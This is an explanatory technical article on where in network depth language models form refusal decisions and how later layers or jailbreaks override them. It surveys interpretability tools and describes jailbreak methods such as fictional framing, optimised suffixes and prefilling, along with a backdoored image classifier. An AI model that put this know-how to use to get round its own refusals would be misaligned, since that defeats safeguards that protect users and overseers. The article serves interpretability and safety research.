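# Where in Network Depth Refusal Decisions Form and Where They Get Overwritten

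## How a language model reaches a refusal, and what "overwritten" could mean

A chat model such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma generates a refusal the same way it generates any other text, by passing the request through a stack of layers. These layers are processing stages of the same general design, and open models commonly have between twenty and eighty of them. Anyone who runs an open model can record the numbers each layer outputs, so researchers can investigate at which layer harmful and harmless requests start to look different, at which layer a refusal forms, and whether later layers weaken or reverse it.

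Some successful attacks suggest that later layers can undo a refusal. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model from Meta, refuses to explain how to make an illegal drug but answers when the same request is framed as part of a piece of fiction. Yet a small classifier trained on the outputs of the middle layers still classifies the fictional request as harmful. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues ask whether the model failed to register the request's harmfulness or registered it without this determining the reply. They argue for the second explanation and describe such signals as "attenuated, overridden, or repurposed in later layers". These are three different events, and a fix for one may not work for another. An earlier example of the general idea is "overthinking", where an intermediate layer gives a better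 answer than the final one.

### From request to next word

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer then adds another vector to the one at each token position.

A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and it is the only place where positions exchange anything. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small conventional neural network) works on each position by itself. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, layer $l$ computes

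$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l)).$$

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before each part uses it. The plus signs mean that each layer only adds to the vector, so the vector at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the attention and MLP parts have written so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever one layer writes available to all later layers until one of them writes its negative.

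After the last layer the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the output matrix, which holds one set of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The product is a score for every possible next token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}},$$

where $z_w$ is the score of token $w$. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. At this level a refusal is nothing more than "I" and then "cannot" outscoring "Sure" and its relatives. Researchers can also apply the output matrix to an earlier layer's vector, a trick they call the logit lens, but the model itself never does. What a middle layer wrote can affect the reply only if it survives in the final sum or if a later layer computes something from it.

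Layer numbers can't be compared directly between models with different numbers of layers. The usual remedy is relative depth, the layer's number divided by the number of layers. Layer 20 has a relative depth of 0.71 in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B and 0.25 in the 80-layer Qwen2.5-72B. This convention has some empirical support. When Csordás and his co-authors fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallow and a deeper Qwen model, layers at equal relative depth matched best. Relative depth is still a rough measure. Some papers count layers from zero and others from one, and in a 19-layer model that difference alone shifts a result by about five percentage points.

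### How refusal gets into the model

After pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text, the model does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Developers then train it to refuse, usually with some mixture of three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to imitate example replies, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own replies, a second model trained on human preferences scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Direct preference optimisation trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse replies, without a scoring model.

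All three methods evaluate the model by its output text. None specifies the layer at which the model should detect harm or form the refusal, so researchers have to find each location by examining the model's internals.

The same training does have a known bias in *when* it acts, and Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain it with a short piece of arithmetic. Let $x$ be a harmful request and $h$ a harmful reply whose first token is $h_1$. The probability of the whole reply factors into

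$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Training can drive the left-hand side to zero by suppressing the first factor alone. In the extreme case, the model never begins a harmful reply but would always finish one if something else supplied the first token. Ordinary training does little to correct this. People who write example replies are unlikely to write one that starts on the harmful instructions and then breaks off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with "I cannot" almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what would follow one.

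Text that begins "I cannot fulfil" rarely goes on to comply with a request, and text that begins "Sure, here is" rarely ends in a refusal. Since a language model conditions each token on all the tokens before it, the first few words of a reply determine much of the rest. Many studies therefore focus on the end of the prompt. Chat models wrap the user's words in a template, which places a few fixed tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) take their measurements at these tokens because the model has processed the whole request by then but has not yet chosen its first word.

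A jailbreak is a rewording or addition that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The main types include role-play and fictional framing, strings of characters that an optimisation program finds and appends to the request, and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply. The optimisation program usually focuses on the opening too. It maximises the probability of an agreeable first phrase, and the model generates the rest.

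The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack. If an attack draws harmful answers to 33 of the 330 requests in HEx-PHI, the test set that Qi and colleagues use, its success rate is 10 per cent. The rate also depends on how replies are judged. Qi and colleagues have GPT-4 grade them, while Arditi and colleagues use a classifier from another test set, HarmBench. A simpler method searches each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts everything else as an answer. It therefore counts gibberish as a successful attack, which matters a good deal when researchers deliberately damage layers.

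### Four readings of "overwritten"

Each layer of a language model only adds to the residual stream. It can't replace a value there the way a computer overwrites memory, so papers use "overwrite" and similar words for several other things. All of these uses assume a harm signal at some earlier layer, meaning that an observer can tell harmful from harmless requests by that layer's activations (the numbers in its vectors). If an attack stops the signal from forming, later layers have nothing to overwrite.

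The most literal meaning of "overwritten" is *erasure*, in which a later layer writes the negative of the harm signal and cancels it. Elhage and colleagues raise the possibility that some attention and MLP components routinely do this to free room in the vector for other information. One rough indicator is the cosine between what a layer writes and what the residual stream already holds. A negative value suggests removal, a positive value suggests strengthening, and a value near zero suggests new material. If the signal has been erased, the accuracy of a new classifier trained on each late layer should fall towards chance, even though classifiers trained on the middle layers succeeded. Researchers have to check more than one token position before concluding that the information is gone, because attention can still retrieve it from any position where it survives.

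*Dilution* needs no cancelling. The signal keeps its size while the vector around it grows. Adding an update $u$ to a vector $h$ changes its squared length to

$$\lVert h+u \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + 2\,h \cdot u + \lVert u \rVert^2,$$

so the vector lengthens unless the update points against it strongly enough to outweigh the last term. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) treats this as a built-in bias of residual networks. Growth would be harmless if later layers used the raw vector, but they use a normalised one, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) draws the consequence that a layer's computation depends far more on the vector's direction than on its scale. A harm signal of 10 units makes up a fifth of a vector of length 50 and a twentieth of a vector of length 200. At growth of 4.5 per cent a layer, the average that *Residual stream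 norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* gives for the older model GPT2-XL, a signal of fixed size loses half its share in about sixteen layers. The same essay suggests why a network might work this way: cancelling an existing feature is hard, and overshadowing it is easy. Under dilution, the raw amount of the harm signal should hold steady from middle to late layers while its share of the vector's length falls.

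In *opposition*, the harm signal may be intact and the refusal may even be under way, but other components push the output towards compliance. Once the final normalisation has fixed the scale, the score of a refusal word is the sum of contributions from each attention and MLP part, so a large negative contribution can offset a large positive one. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, call the component that raises the score a "writer" and the one that lowers it an "opposer". Under opposition, damping the opposer should restore the refusal without any added push towards it.

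The last possibility is *disconnection*, in which the model recognises harm but this recognition fails to trigger a refusal. This assumes that the model represents harm and refusal separately. The harm direction is the direction in activation space that separates harmful from harmless requests. The refusal direction is the one that makes a model refuse when added and comply when removed. If the two differ, a request can score high on harm and low on refusal. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, interpret jailbreaks as breaking the association between early recognition and the middle-layer processing that leads to a refusal. *HARC* (2026) offers a related hypothesis, that some attacks suppress the refusal direction whether or not the harm signal is present. Under disconnection, the harm signal should stay readable into the late layers while the components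 that write refusals contribute little, and supplying those components with the missing input should restore the refusal.

Erasure, dilution, opposition and disconnection can occur together, and they are easy to confuse from a single measurement. A classifier trained on a middle layer and applied unchanged to a late one may fail because the signal was erased or diluted, or because the model moved the same information to a different direction. A classifier that succeeds at every layer is evidence against erasure, but it doesn't distinguish opposition from disconnection. Telling those two apart requires an intervention, because both leave the signal in place.

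### Depth and time

Everything so far concerns a single pass through the layers, which produces one token. A 300-token reply takes 300 passes, so the events that produce or overwrite a refusal lie on a grid of layers and token positions. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) copies activations from a harmful prompt's run into the run of a matched harmless prompt, one group of layers and one token position at a time, and checks which copies cause a refusal.

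Within a pass, information on this grid moves only from lower layers to higher ones and, through attention, from earlier tokens to later ones. What the last layers compute can reach the early layers of the next pass only through the one token the model has just chosen. A small change in the late layers that switches the opening word from "I" to "Sure" therefore has a large effect, because every layer in the next pass processes "Sure" as part of the text.

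A refusal can fail along either axis, layer depth or time. Late layers might tip the first word towards compliance even though the middle layers held a clear harm signal. A prefilling attack can leave the model's processing of the request unchanged and change only the reply, by starting it with several compliant words that the model did not choose. The model can also recover along either axis, because the reply so far is part of its input, and a model halfway through a harmful answer has more evidence of harm than it had at the start. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer extend the time axis, putting hundreds of tokens between the request and the first word of the answer.

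The field's use of "depth" can obscure the difference between layers and token positions. When Qi and colleagues call for "deep" alignment, they mean alignment that extends further into the reply, not through more layers. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, likewise define "generation depth" as the number of reply tokens since the prompt, and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses "alignment depth" in the same sense. A model can be deeply aligned in this sense even if its refusals depend on only a few layers. Conversely, a study that measures every layer but only at the last token of the prompt could find a clear refusal in a model that complies once someone else writes the first five words of its reply.

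## Tools for reading and testing a decision at each layer

Researchers can study how a refusal develops across layers by reading activations or by changing them. To read a layer, they convert its activations into something a person can interpret, such as a list of likely next words or a harmfulness score. To intervene, they change the activations and see whether the reply changes. Reading shows that information is present, but it takes an intervention to show that the model uses it, because a layer can hold information that no later layer uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, therefore recommends using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them. Attribution methods fall between reading and intervening, because they calculate how much each component contributed to the output without running an altered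 model.

### A worked example in three numbers

Real residual vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses three, which are enough to show how the tools differ. The first is the harm signal. The second is refusal minus compliance, so positive values favour refusing and negative values favour answering. The third stands for everything else in the vector, such as topic and grammar. A harmful prompt with a jailbreak and its harmless twin pass through a model as follows.

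| Point in the model | Harmful prompt | Harmless twin | Length of the harmful prompt's vector | Harm as a share of that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 10 | (4, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) | 5 | 0.80 |
| After layer 20 | (4, 8, 8) | (0, −5, 8) | 12 | 0.33 |
| End | (4, −5, 20) | (0, −5, 20) | 21 | 0.19 |

After layer 20, the model is on course to refuse the harmful prompt, but a late layer then adds −13 on the refusal axis and the model complies. The harm signal stays at 4 throughout, so it is not erased. It is diluted, because its share of the vector shrinks, but the late layer's opposing contribution causes the flip.

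### Reading a layer through the output matrix

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) described in *interpreting GPT*, applies the model's last steps to an earlier layer. With $h_\ell$ for the vector after layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ for the output matrix, its reading is

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

In GPT-2, readings from the early layers were nonsense or shallow guesses. Through the later layers, the readings moved gradually towards the final prediction, often getting close well before the last layer.

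For the worked example, suppose the normalisation divides the vector by its length, and the output matrix multiplies the second number by 10 to give a refusal word's lead in score over a compliant word. The leads are 0 after layer 10, 6.7 after layer 20 and −2.4 at the end. If only those two words compete, the probability of refusal goes from 50 per cent to 99.9 and then to 8. The lens shows this flip from refusal to compliance, but it does not show the harm signal, because harm doesn't affect either word's score until a layer converts it into refusal. *PatchLens* (2026) gives both warnings in general form: later layers may overwrite the top-ranked token, and information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

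Small differences in the lens formula also affect how confident a layer's prediction looks. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) uses the lens to measure how uncertain each layer's prediction is, but its formula leaves out the final normalisation. In the worked example, that would change the leads of 6.7 and −2.4 to 80 and −50. The winning words would stay the same, but both predictions would look nearly certain, so confidence can't be compared between versions with and without the normalisation.

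*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact interpretation of the logit lens. The model's real output comes from $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add, and the lens sets those additions to zero. A reading at layer 20 is therefore what the model would output if every layer after 20 added nothing. The model was never trained in that condition, so if the later layers' additions are far from zero on average, the final layers may have come to depend on them, and removing them distorts the reading.

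A more basic problem is that a middle layer may store a concept in a different direction from the one the output matrix uses. nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, which would make the lens useless. GPT-2 mostly keeps the same directions across layers, but other models don't. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction was often just the input token. The lens was also biased towards some words over others. This bias was 4 or 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, while the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

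The tuned lens is their correction. It gives each layer its own matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$, which translate that layer's vectors into the form the output expects:

$$p^{\mathrm{tuned}}_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

The rest of the model stays frozen. Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between this reading and the model's final output. Training a full set takes under an hour on a machine with eight graphics cards. The readings were less biased and predicted text better than the logit lens's at every depth. Belrose and colleagues also found that, at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output were largely the ones whose removal most changed the model's output (a rank correlation of 0.89). A lens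 trained on a base model worked nearly as well on its chat version, which is useful for studying refusal.

The choice of lens can change the depth at which a decision appears to form. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a small model completes a text with "worst" as the opposite of "best". The logit lens shows the relevant machinery only in the last three layers, 9 to 11, while the tuned lens shows it six layers earlier. In the middle layers, a learned lens raised decoding accuracy from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36. If a paper places a refusal in the final quarter of a model using only the logit lens, it may have located only the point where the refusal becomes readable in output words.

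The tuned lens errs in the opposite direction. It is trained to match the final answer, so it can learn to predict what later layers will do. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites the finding that it tends to skip ahead to the answer on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps. Suppose that in the worked example a harm signal of 4 nearly always leads to refusal on ordinary text. The tuned lens could then confidently predict "refuse" after layer 10, when the refusal coordinate is still 0, and on the jailbroken prompt that prediction would be wrong. A reader who mistook the prediction for a decision would conclude that a refusal had been overwritten, when none had yet formed at layer 10.

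Early-layer readings also need caution because they favour common tokens. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that the ten most frequent tokens in the language made up more than 75 per cent of the tuned lens's top predictions at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, against 33 per cent of the final predictions. About 80 per cent of those early predictions changed by the final layer. A common opening word such as "I" in an early layer may therefore reflect its frequency more than the request, and most intermediate predictions change even on harmless text.

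The newest variant is the Jacobian lens, from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In place of a map trained to match the final answer, they calculate how a small change at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ shifts the final vector there and at later positions $t'$, and average this over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad p^{J}_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

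The result lists words that the layer's contents tend to make the model produce, now or later. It can bring out concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply, which the other two lenses do poorly. The readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they reduce to the next token. Barez and colleagues put the informative range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38 to 92 per cent of depth. A late push that occurs only under attack will hardly show up, because the map is averaged over ordinary text.

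### Probes, directions and cosines

Lenses are limited to words. A probe can look for any property that has labelled examples. To build one for harm, researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, record the vector at one layer and token position, and train a small classifier, usually a linear one:

$$\hat{y} = g(w \cdot h_\ell + b),$$

where $w$ holds one weight per entry of the vector, $b$ is an offset and $g$ converts the total into a prediction. They repeat this for each layer and test on prompts that they kept out of training.

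The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1.0 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. If three harmful prompts score 5, 4 and 2 and three harmless ones score 3, 1 and 0, the harmful prompt wins eight of the nine possible pairings, for an AUROC of 0.89. Cohen's d measures the distance between the groups in units of their spread:

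$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\mathrm{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\mathrm{harmless}}}{s},$$

where $s$ is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5, a d of 1 to about 0.76 and a d of 2 to about 0.92. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports both measures, with AUROC as the main one because it doesn't depend on where the classifier draws its line.

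In the worked example, a probe trained on any of the three layers separates harmful prompts (4) from harmless ones (0) with an AUROC of 1.0, despite the dilution, as long as the spread of prompts along the harm axis stays small. If the spread instead grows in step with the vector's length, from 1 to 2.4 to 4.2, then d, the gap divided by the spread, falls from 4 to 1.7 to 0.95. AUROC falls from nearly 1.0 to 0.88 to 0.75, even though the signal hasn't changed. Preprocessing can also make an intact signal look erased. If a researcher scales every vector to length 1, trains a probe on layer 10 and reuses it on later layers, a cut-off halfway between 0 and 0.80 will miss the harm signal at 0.33 and 0.19. Training a new probe at each layer avoids this problem, but falling accuracy is still weak evidence of erasure unless the researcher has also checked the spread.

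A high probe score can also mislead, because harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in style and vocabulary. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models that exceeded 98 per cent accuracy on prompts from the datasets used to train the probes. A naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84 to 100 per cent. The team then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content in the harmful prompts with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure. The probes still classified 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless rewrites as malicious, because they had learned the form of a harmful instruction more than its content. When GPT-4o also rephrased the instructions, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100 per cent.

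A probe on Gemma-3-27b labelled none of the prompts in HarmBench, an unseen set, as harmful. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts and accuracy depends on the cut-off, so the probe might still rank them above harmless ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used harder examples and AUROC, which needs no cut-off. Its training set, XSTest, pairs questions about killing a person with questions about killing a Python process, so alarming words appear in both classes. On XSTest, the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On a second set, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of prompts that only sound harmful. The probes therefore probably detect something about harm beyond the words, but how much depends on the test set. This is a problem for studying jailbreaks because fictional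 framing changes the style of a request, and a probe that relies on style can miss a signal that the model still has.

Barez and colleagues recommend a control task that trains the same kind of probe on the same prompts with random labels. Subtracting the control probe's accuracy from the real probe's gives the selectivity, which helps detect a probe powerful enough to fit any labels. A text-only baseline is the better check for a probe that relies on style, because style is a real regularity in the data and selectivity doesn't rule it out.

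Probes learn whatever weights classify best. Difference-in-means uses a simpler calculation. For each layer, average the vectors for harmful prompts, average those for harmless prompts and subtract:

$$r_\ell = \mu_\ell^{\mathrm{harmful}} - \mu_\ell^{\mathrm{harmless}}.$$

Arditi and colleagues used 128 prompts of each kind and computed one such vector for every layer and every template token after the request. They then used separate prompts to choose the vector that worked best when removed from harmful prompts and added to harmless ones. This selection matters because the subtraction picks up everything that differs between the groups. In the worked example, it gives a pure harm direction after layer 10, (4, 0, 0), a mostly refusal direction after layer 20, (4, 13, 0), and the pure harm direction again at the end. A vector called "the refusal direction" because it came from harmful and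 harmless prompts may therefore represent either harm or refusal.

To compare directions, researchers use the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert},$$

which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine between the layer-10 and layer-20 directions above is 0.29. It would be easy to conclude that the model had rotated its idea of harm, when it had only added a refusal beside it. The harm shares in the table are cosines as well, between the prompt's vector and the harm axis.

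Whether a cosine is large or small depends on the setting. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so 0.1 is small but may still be meaningful. In real activations, a few very large entries can dominate the calculation and make unrelated vectors look alike. Tsatsos found that later training rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees (cosines of 0.96 to 0.82), yet old probes lost at most 0.011 of AUROC on XSTest. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, also rotated 38 directions unrelated to safety by comparable amounts. Without such controls, a rotated harm direction is weak evidence that a model has changed how it handles harm.

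### Changing a layer to see what it causes

Activation patching takes a value from one run and puts it into another. Researchers run prompt A and save its activations, then run prompt B. At a chosen layer and token position they replace B's activation with A's and let the remaining layers continue. If $y$ is an output measure, such as the refusal score minus the compliance score, the patch's effect is

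$$\frac{y_{\mathrm{patched}} - y_B}{y_A - y_B}.$$

It is 0 when the patch changes nothing and 1 when it carries over the whole difference.

Gupta and colleagues used a patch of this kind to check their tuned-lens readings. They took the vector at the answer position from a sentiment question and inserted it into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. When they patched early layers, Pythia-6.9B still answered with A, B, C or D. Beyond a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative", as if it were doing the sentiment task. The depth of this change matched the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. Agreement between a reading and an intervention is much stronger evidence than either alone.

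In the worked example, let A be the same harmful request without the jailbreak. A has the same values after layers 10 and 20, but it ends at (4, 8, 20) and gets a refusal. Patching A's vector into the jailbroken run after layer 10 or 20 changes nothing, because the two vectors are identical there. The late layer will still add −13 if that change comes from the jailbreak's wording at earlier positions. Patching that late layer's output fully restores the refusal, an effect of 1. Patching the final vector does too, but this is weak evidence because the final vector always determines the next word. In a sweep through the layers, the first layer where the effect appears is therefore the informative one. The result also depends on which positions and components the researcher copies, and a patch can produce a mixture of activations that no real prompt would.

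Ablation removes something. To ablate a direction $\hat{r}$ of length 1, subtract the part of the vector that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (\hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}.$$

To ablate a whole component, researchers set its output to zero, to its average over a dataset (mean ablation), or to its value on another, randomly chosen input (resampling ablation). The choice can change the measured effect. In the worked example, zeroing the late layer leaves the harmful prompt at +8, a firm refusal. The layer adds −13 on the harmful prompt and 0 on the twin, for an average of −6.5, so mean ablation leaves the harmful prompt at +1.5. Both restore the refusal, but zeroing also removes whatever the layer contributes to every prompt. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) zeroed late attention and late MLPs separately to see which of them made answers less accurate after false examples.

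Null results from ablation are hard to interpret. If removing a direction changes nothing, the model may encode the same information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out. Removing the concept of harm from the jailbroken prompt also can't reduce refusals, because the model already complies, so this null result doesn't show that harm plays no part in refusal. This test needs requests that the model refuses. Positive results can also mislead, because imperfect removal can damage other concepts and break the behaviour for unrelated reasons.

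Steering adds a direction, scaled by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, r.$$

Arditi and colleagues add their vector at full size to the layer it came from, at every token position. If the reply turns into a refusal, the direction is sufficient to cause one. But steering can produce a refusal even when the harm signal was never missing. For example, if layers 11 to 20 write two units of refusal for every unit of harm, doubling the harm signal to 8 after layer 10 would raise the refusal coordinate to 16. The −13 from the late layers would then leave 3, and the model would refuse. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction can also disrupt a model, so the effect should be compared with that of a random direction of equal length. In Kompella and Mahajan's experiment, the harm direction turned 65 per cent of harmful answers into refusals, and a random one turned about 13 per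 cent.

### Dividing the output among components

Direct logit attribution splits the lead of a refusal word over a compliant one into one term for each attention and MLP part $c$, based on the vector $u_c$ that the part wrote:

$$z_{\mathrm{refuse}} - z_{\mathrm{comply}} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_c (w_{\mathrm{refuse}} - w_{\mathrm{comply}}) \cdot u_c.$$

Here $w$ is a word's row in the output matrix and $s$ is the scale that the final normalisation applied. The starting token vector also gets a term, and the formula omits the normalisation's learned constants. In the worked example, layers 1 to 10 contribute 0, layers 11 to 20 contribute +3.8 and the late layer contributes −6.2, for a final lead of −2.4. Unlike the logit lens, the method identifies which part of the network changed the lead.

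Direct attribution counts only what each part wrote directly onto the output words. The layer that first wrote the harm signal gets zero, even if every later refusal depended on it. The method also misses dilution. If the late −13 is removed but the third number still grows from 8 to 20, the refusal word's lead falls from 6.7 to 3.7. Direct attribution assigns nothing to that growth, because it changes only $s$. Late layers also tend to produce large terms of opposite sign. A total of −13 could consist of −30 from one part and +17 from its neighbour, and reporting only the −30 would overstate its importance. For this reason, Kompella and Mahajan treated their own late terms with caution and relied on a gradient method, which also revealed, in a second model, an opposing component that the direct method had missed.

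That method, gradient-times-activation attribution, multiplies each part's output by the sensitivity of the result to it:

$$A_c = u_c \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial u_c}.$$

This estimates how much $y$ would fall if the part's output were set to zero, including effects that pass through later layers. If $y$ is the refusal coordinate and layers 11 to 20 again write two units of refusal per unit of harm, the part that wrote the harm signal of 4 gets a score of 4 × 2 = 8, while direct attribution gave it zero. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every part, while ablation takes a separate run for each.

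The estimate assumes that the slope at the current value holds down to zero, and often it doesn't. Suppose the late layer works like a switch, adding its −13 whenever the harm signal exceeds 1. When the signal is 4, a small change in it doesn't affect the push, so the slope is zero and the method gives harm no role, even though removing the harm signal would stop the push. Researchers commonly rank components by gradient and then ablate or patch the top few. This catches components that ranked too high but misses a switch like this one, because components that score near zero are never tested.

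## Overthinking: when a model is right midway and wrong at the end

Researchers studied overthinking, in which later layers turn a correct intermediate answer into a wrong one, before anyone looked for reversed refusals. The word has since gained a second meaning. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses it for reasoning models that write down a correct answer, keep reasoning and finish on a wrong one. This happens across tokens, while the original kind of overthinking happens between layers in a single pass.

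### Image classifiers with early exits

The layer-by-layer meaning of "overthinking" comes from *Shallow-Deep Networks* by Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018). They attached six small classifiers to each of four standard image classifiers, at points where the network had done roughly 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 per cent of its computation. In one version they froze the original network and trained only the added classifiers, which gave six intermediate predictions without changing the final one.

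Intermediate classifiers could have correctly labelled 95 per cent of images in CIFAR-10, an easy dataset with ten classes, and 69 per cent in the harder Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. Kaya and his co-authors call the unneeded computation in later layers the wasteful effect. The destructive effect, in which a correct intermediate label becomes wrong by the final layer, is the one that matters for refusal. The network VGG-16 mislabelled 41 per cent of Tiny ImageNet images, including 16 per cent of all images that at least one intermediate classifier had labelled correctly. In the worst cases, about half of a network's errors were of this type.

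These figures are an upper bound, because they count an input as correct if any one of seven predictions is right. Achieving them in practice requires a rule for when to stop. The obvious rule is to exit at the first classifier whose top probability passes a threshold. With the original weights frozen, this raised VGG-16's accuracy from 58.6 to 60.4 per cent, less than 2 of the 16 available percentage points. The rule usually did not exit at the correct answers that later layers overturned, because their average confidence was only about 0.3, against 0.6 for other correct predictions.

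Early exit did much better against an attack. Kaya and colleagues tested a VGG-16 network with a backdoor, a hidden flaw planted during training. The backdoor made the network label almost any image with a small white square in the corner as a dog. On images with the square, the fourth intermediate classifier was right 87 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 76 per cent at the fifth, 38 at the sixth and 12 at the output. Exiting as soon as a classifier was confident enough brought accuracy back to 84 per cent. Stopping early would be a strong defence against jailbreaks if they worked on chat models the way this trigger worked on VGG-16.

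### False examples in the prompt

Halawi and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They used few-shot prompts, which give solved examples before a new question. A prompt might list film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and end with an unlabelled one. They mainly compared prompts whose examples had correct labels with prompts whose labels were permuted, so that every class consistently carried another class's label. The experiments covered 14 text classification datasets, from sentiment to news topics, and 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters.

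With 40 examples in the prompt, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 28 percentage points less accurate with permuted labels than with correct ones. Random labels lowered its accuracy by 15 points. On tasks with more than two labels, permuted labels made the model about twice as likely to give the specific wrong label that the permutation assigned, so its errors came partly from imitating the false pattern.

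The team then used the logit lens to decode an answer from every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were true or false. From what they call the critical layer onward, accuracy rose with true examples and fell with false ones. They define the critical layer as the first layer where the accuracy gap reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, it was between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on all but two datasets. It was at layers 13 to 17 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and at layer 9 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B, so the relative depth ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5.

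They then zeroed late attention, late MLPs or both, where "late" means after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Labels in the prompt | Full model | Without late attention | Without late MLPs | Without late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Permuted | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
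| GPT-J | Correct | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT2-XL | Permuted | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT2-XL | Correct | 54.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | Permuted | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |
| GPT-NeoX | Correct | 61.7 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 62.2 |

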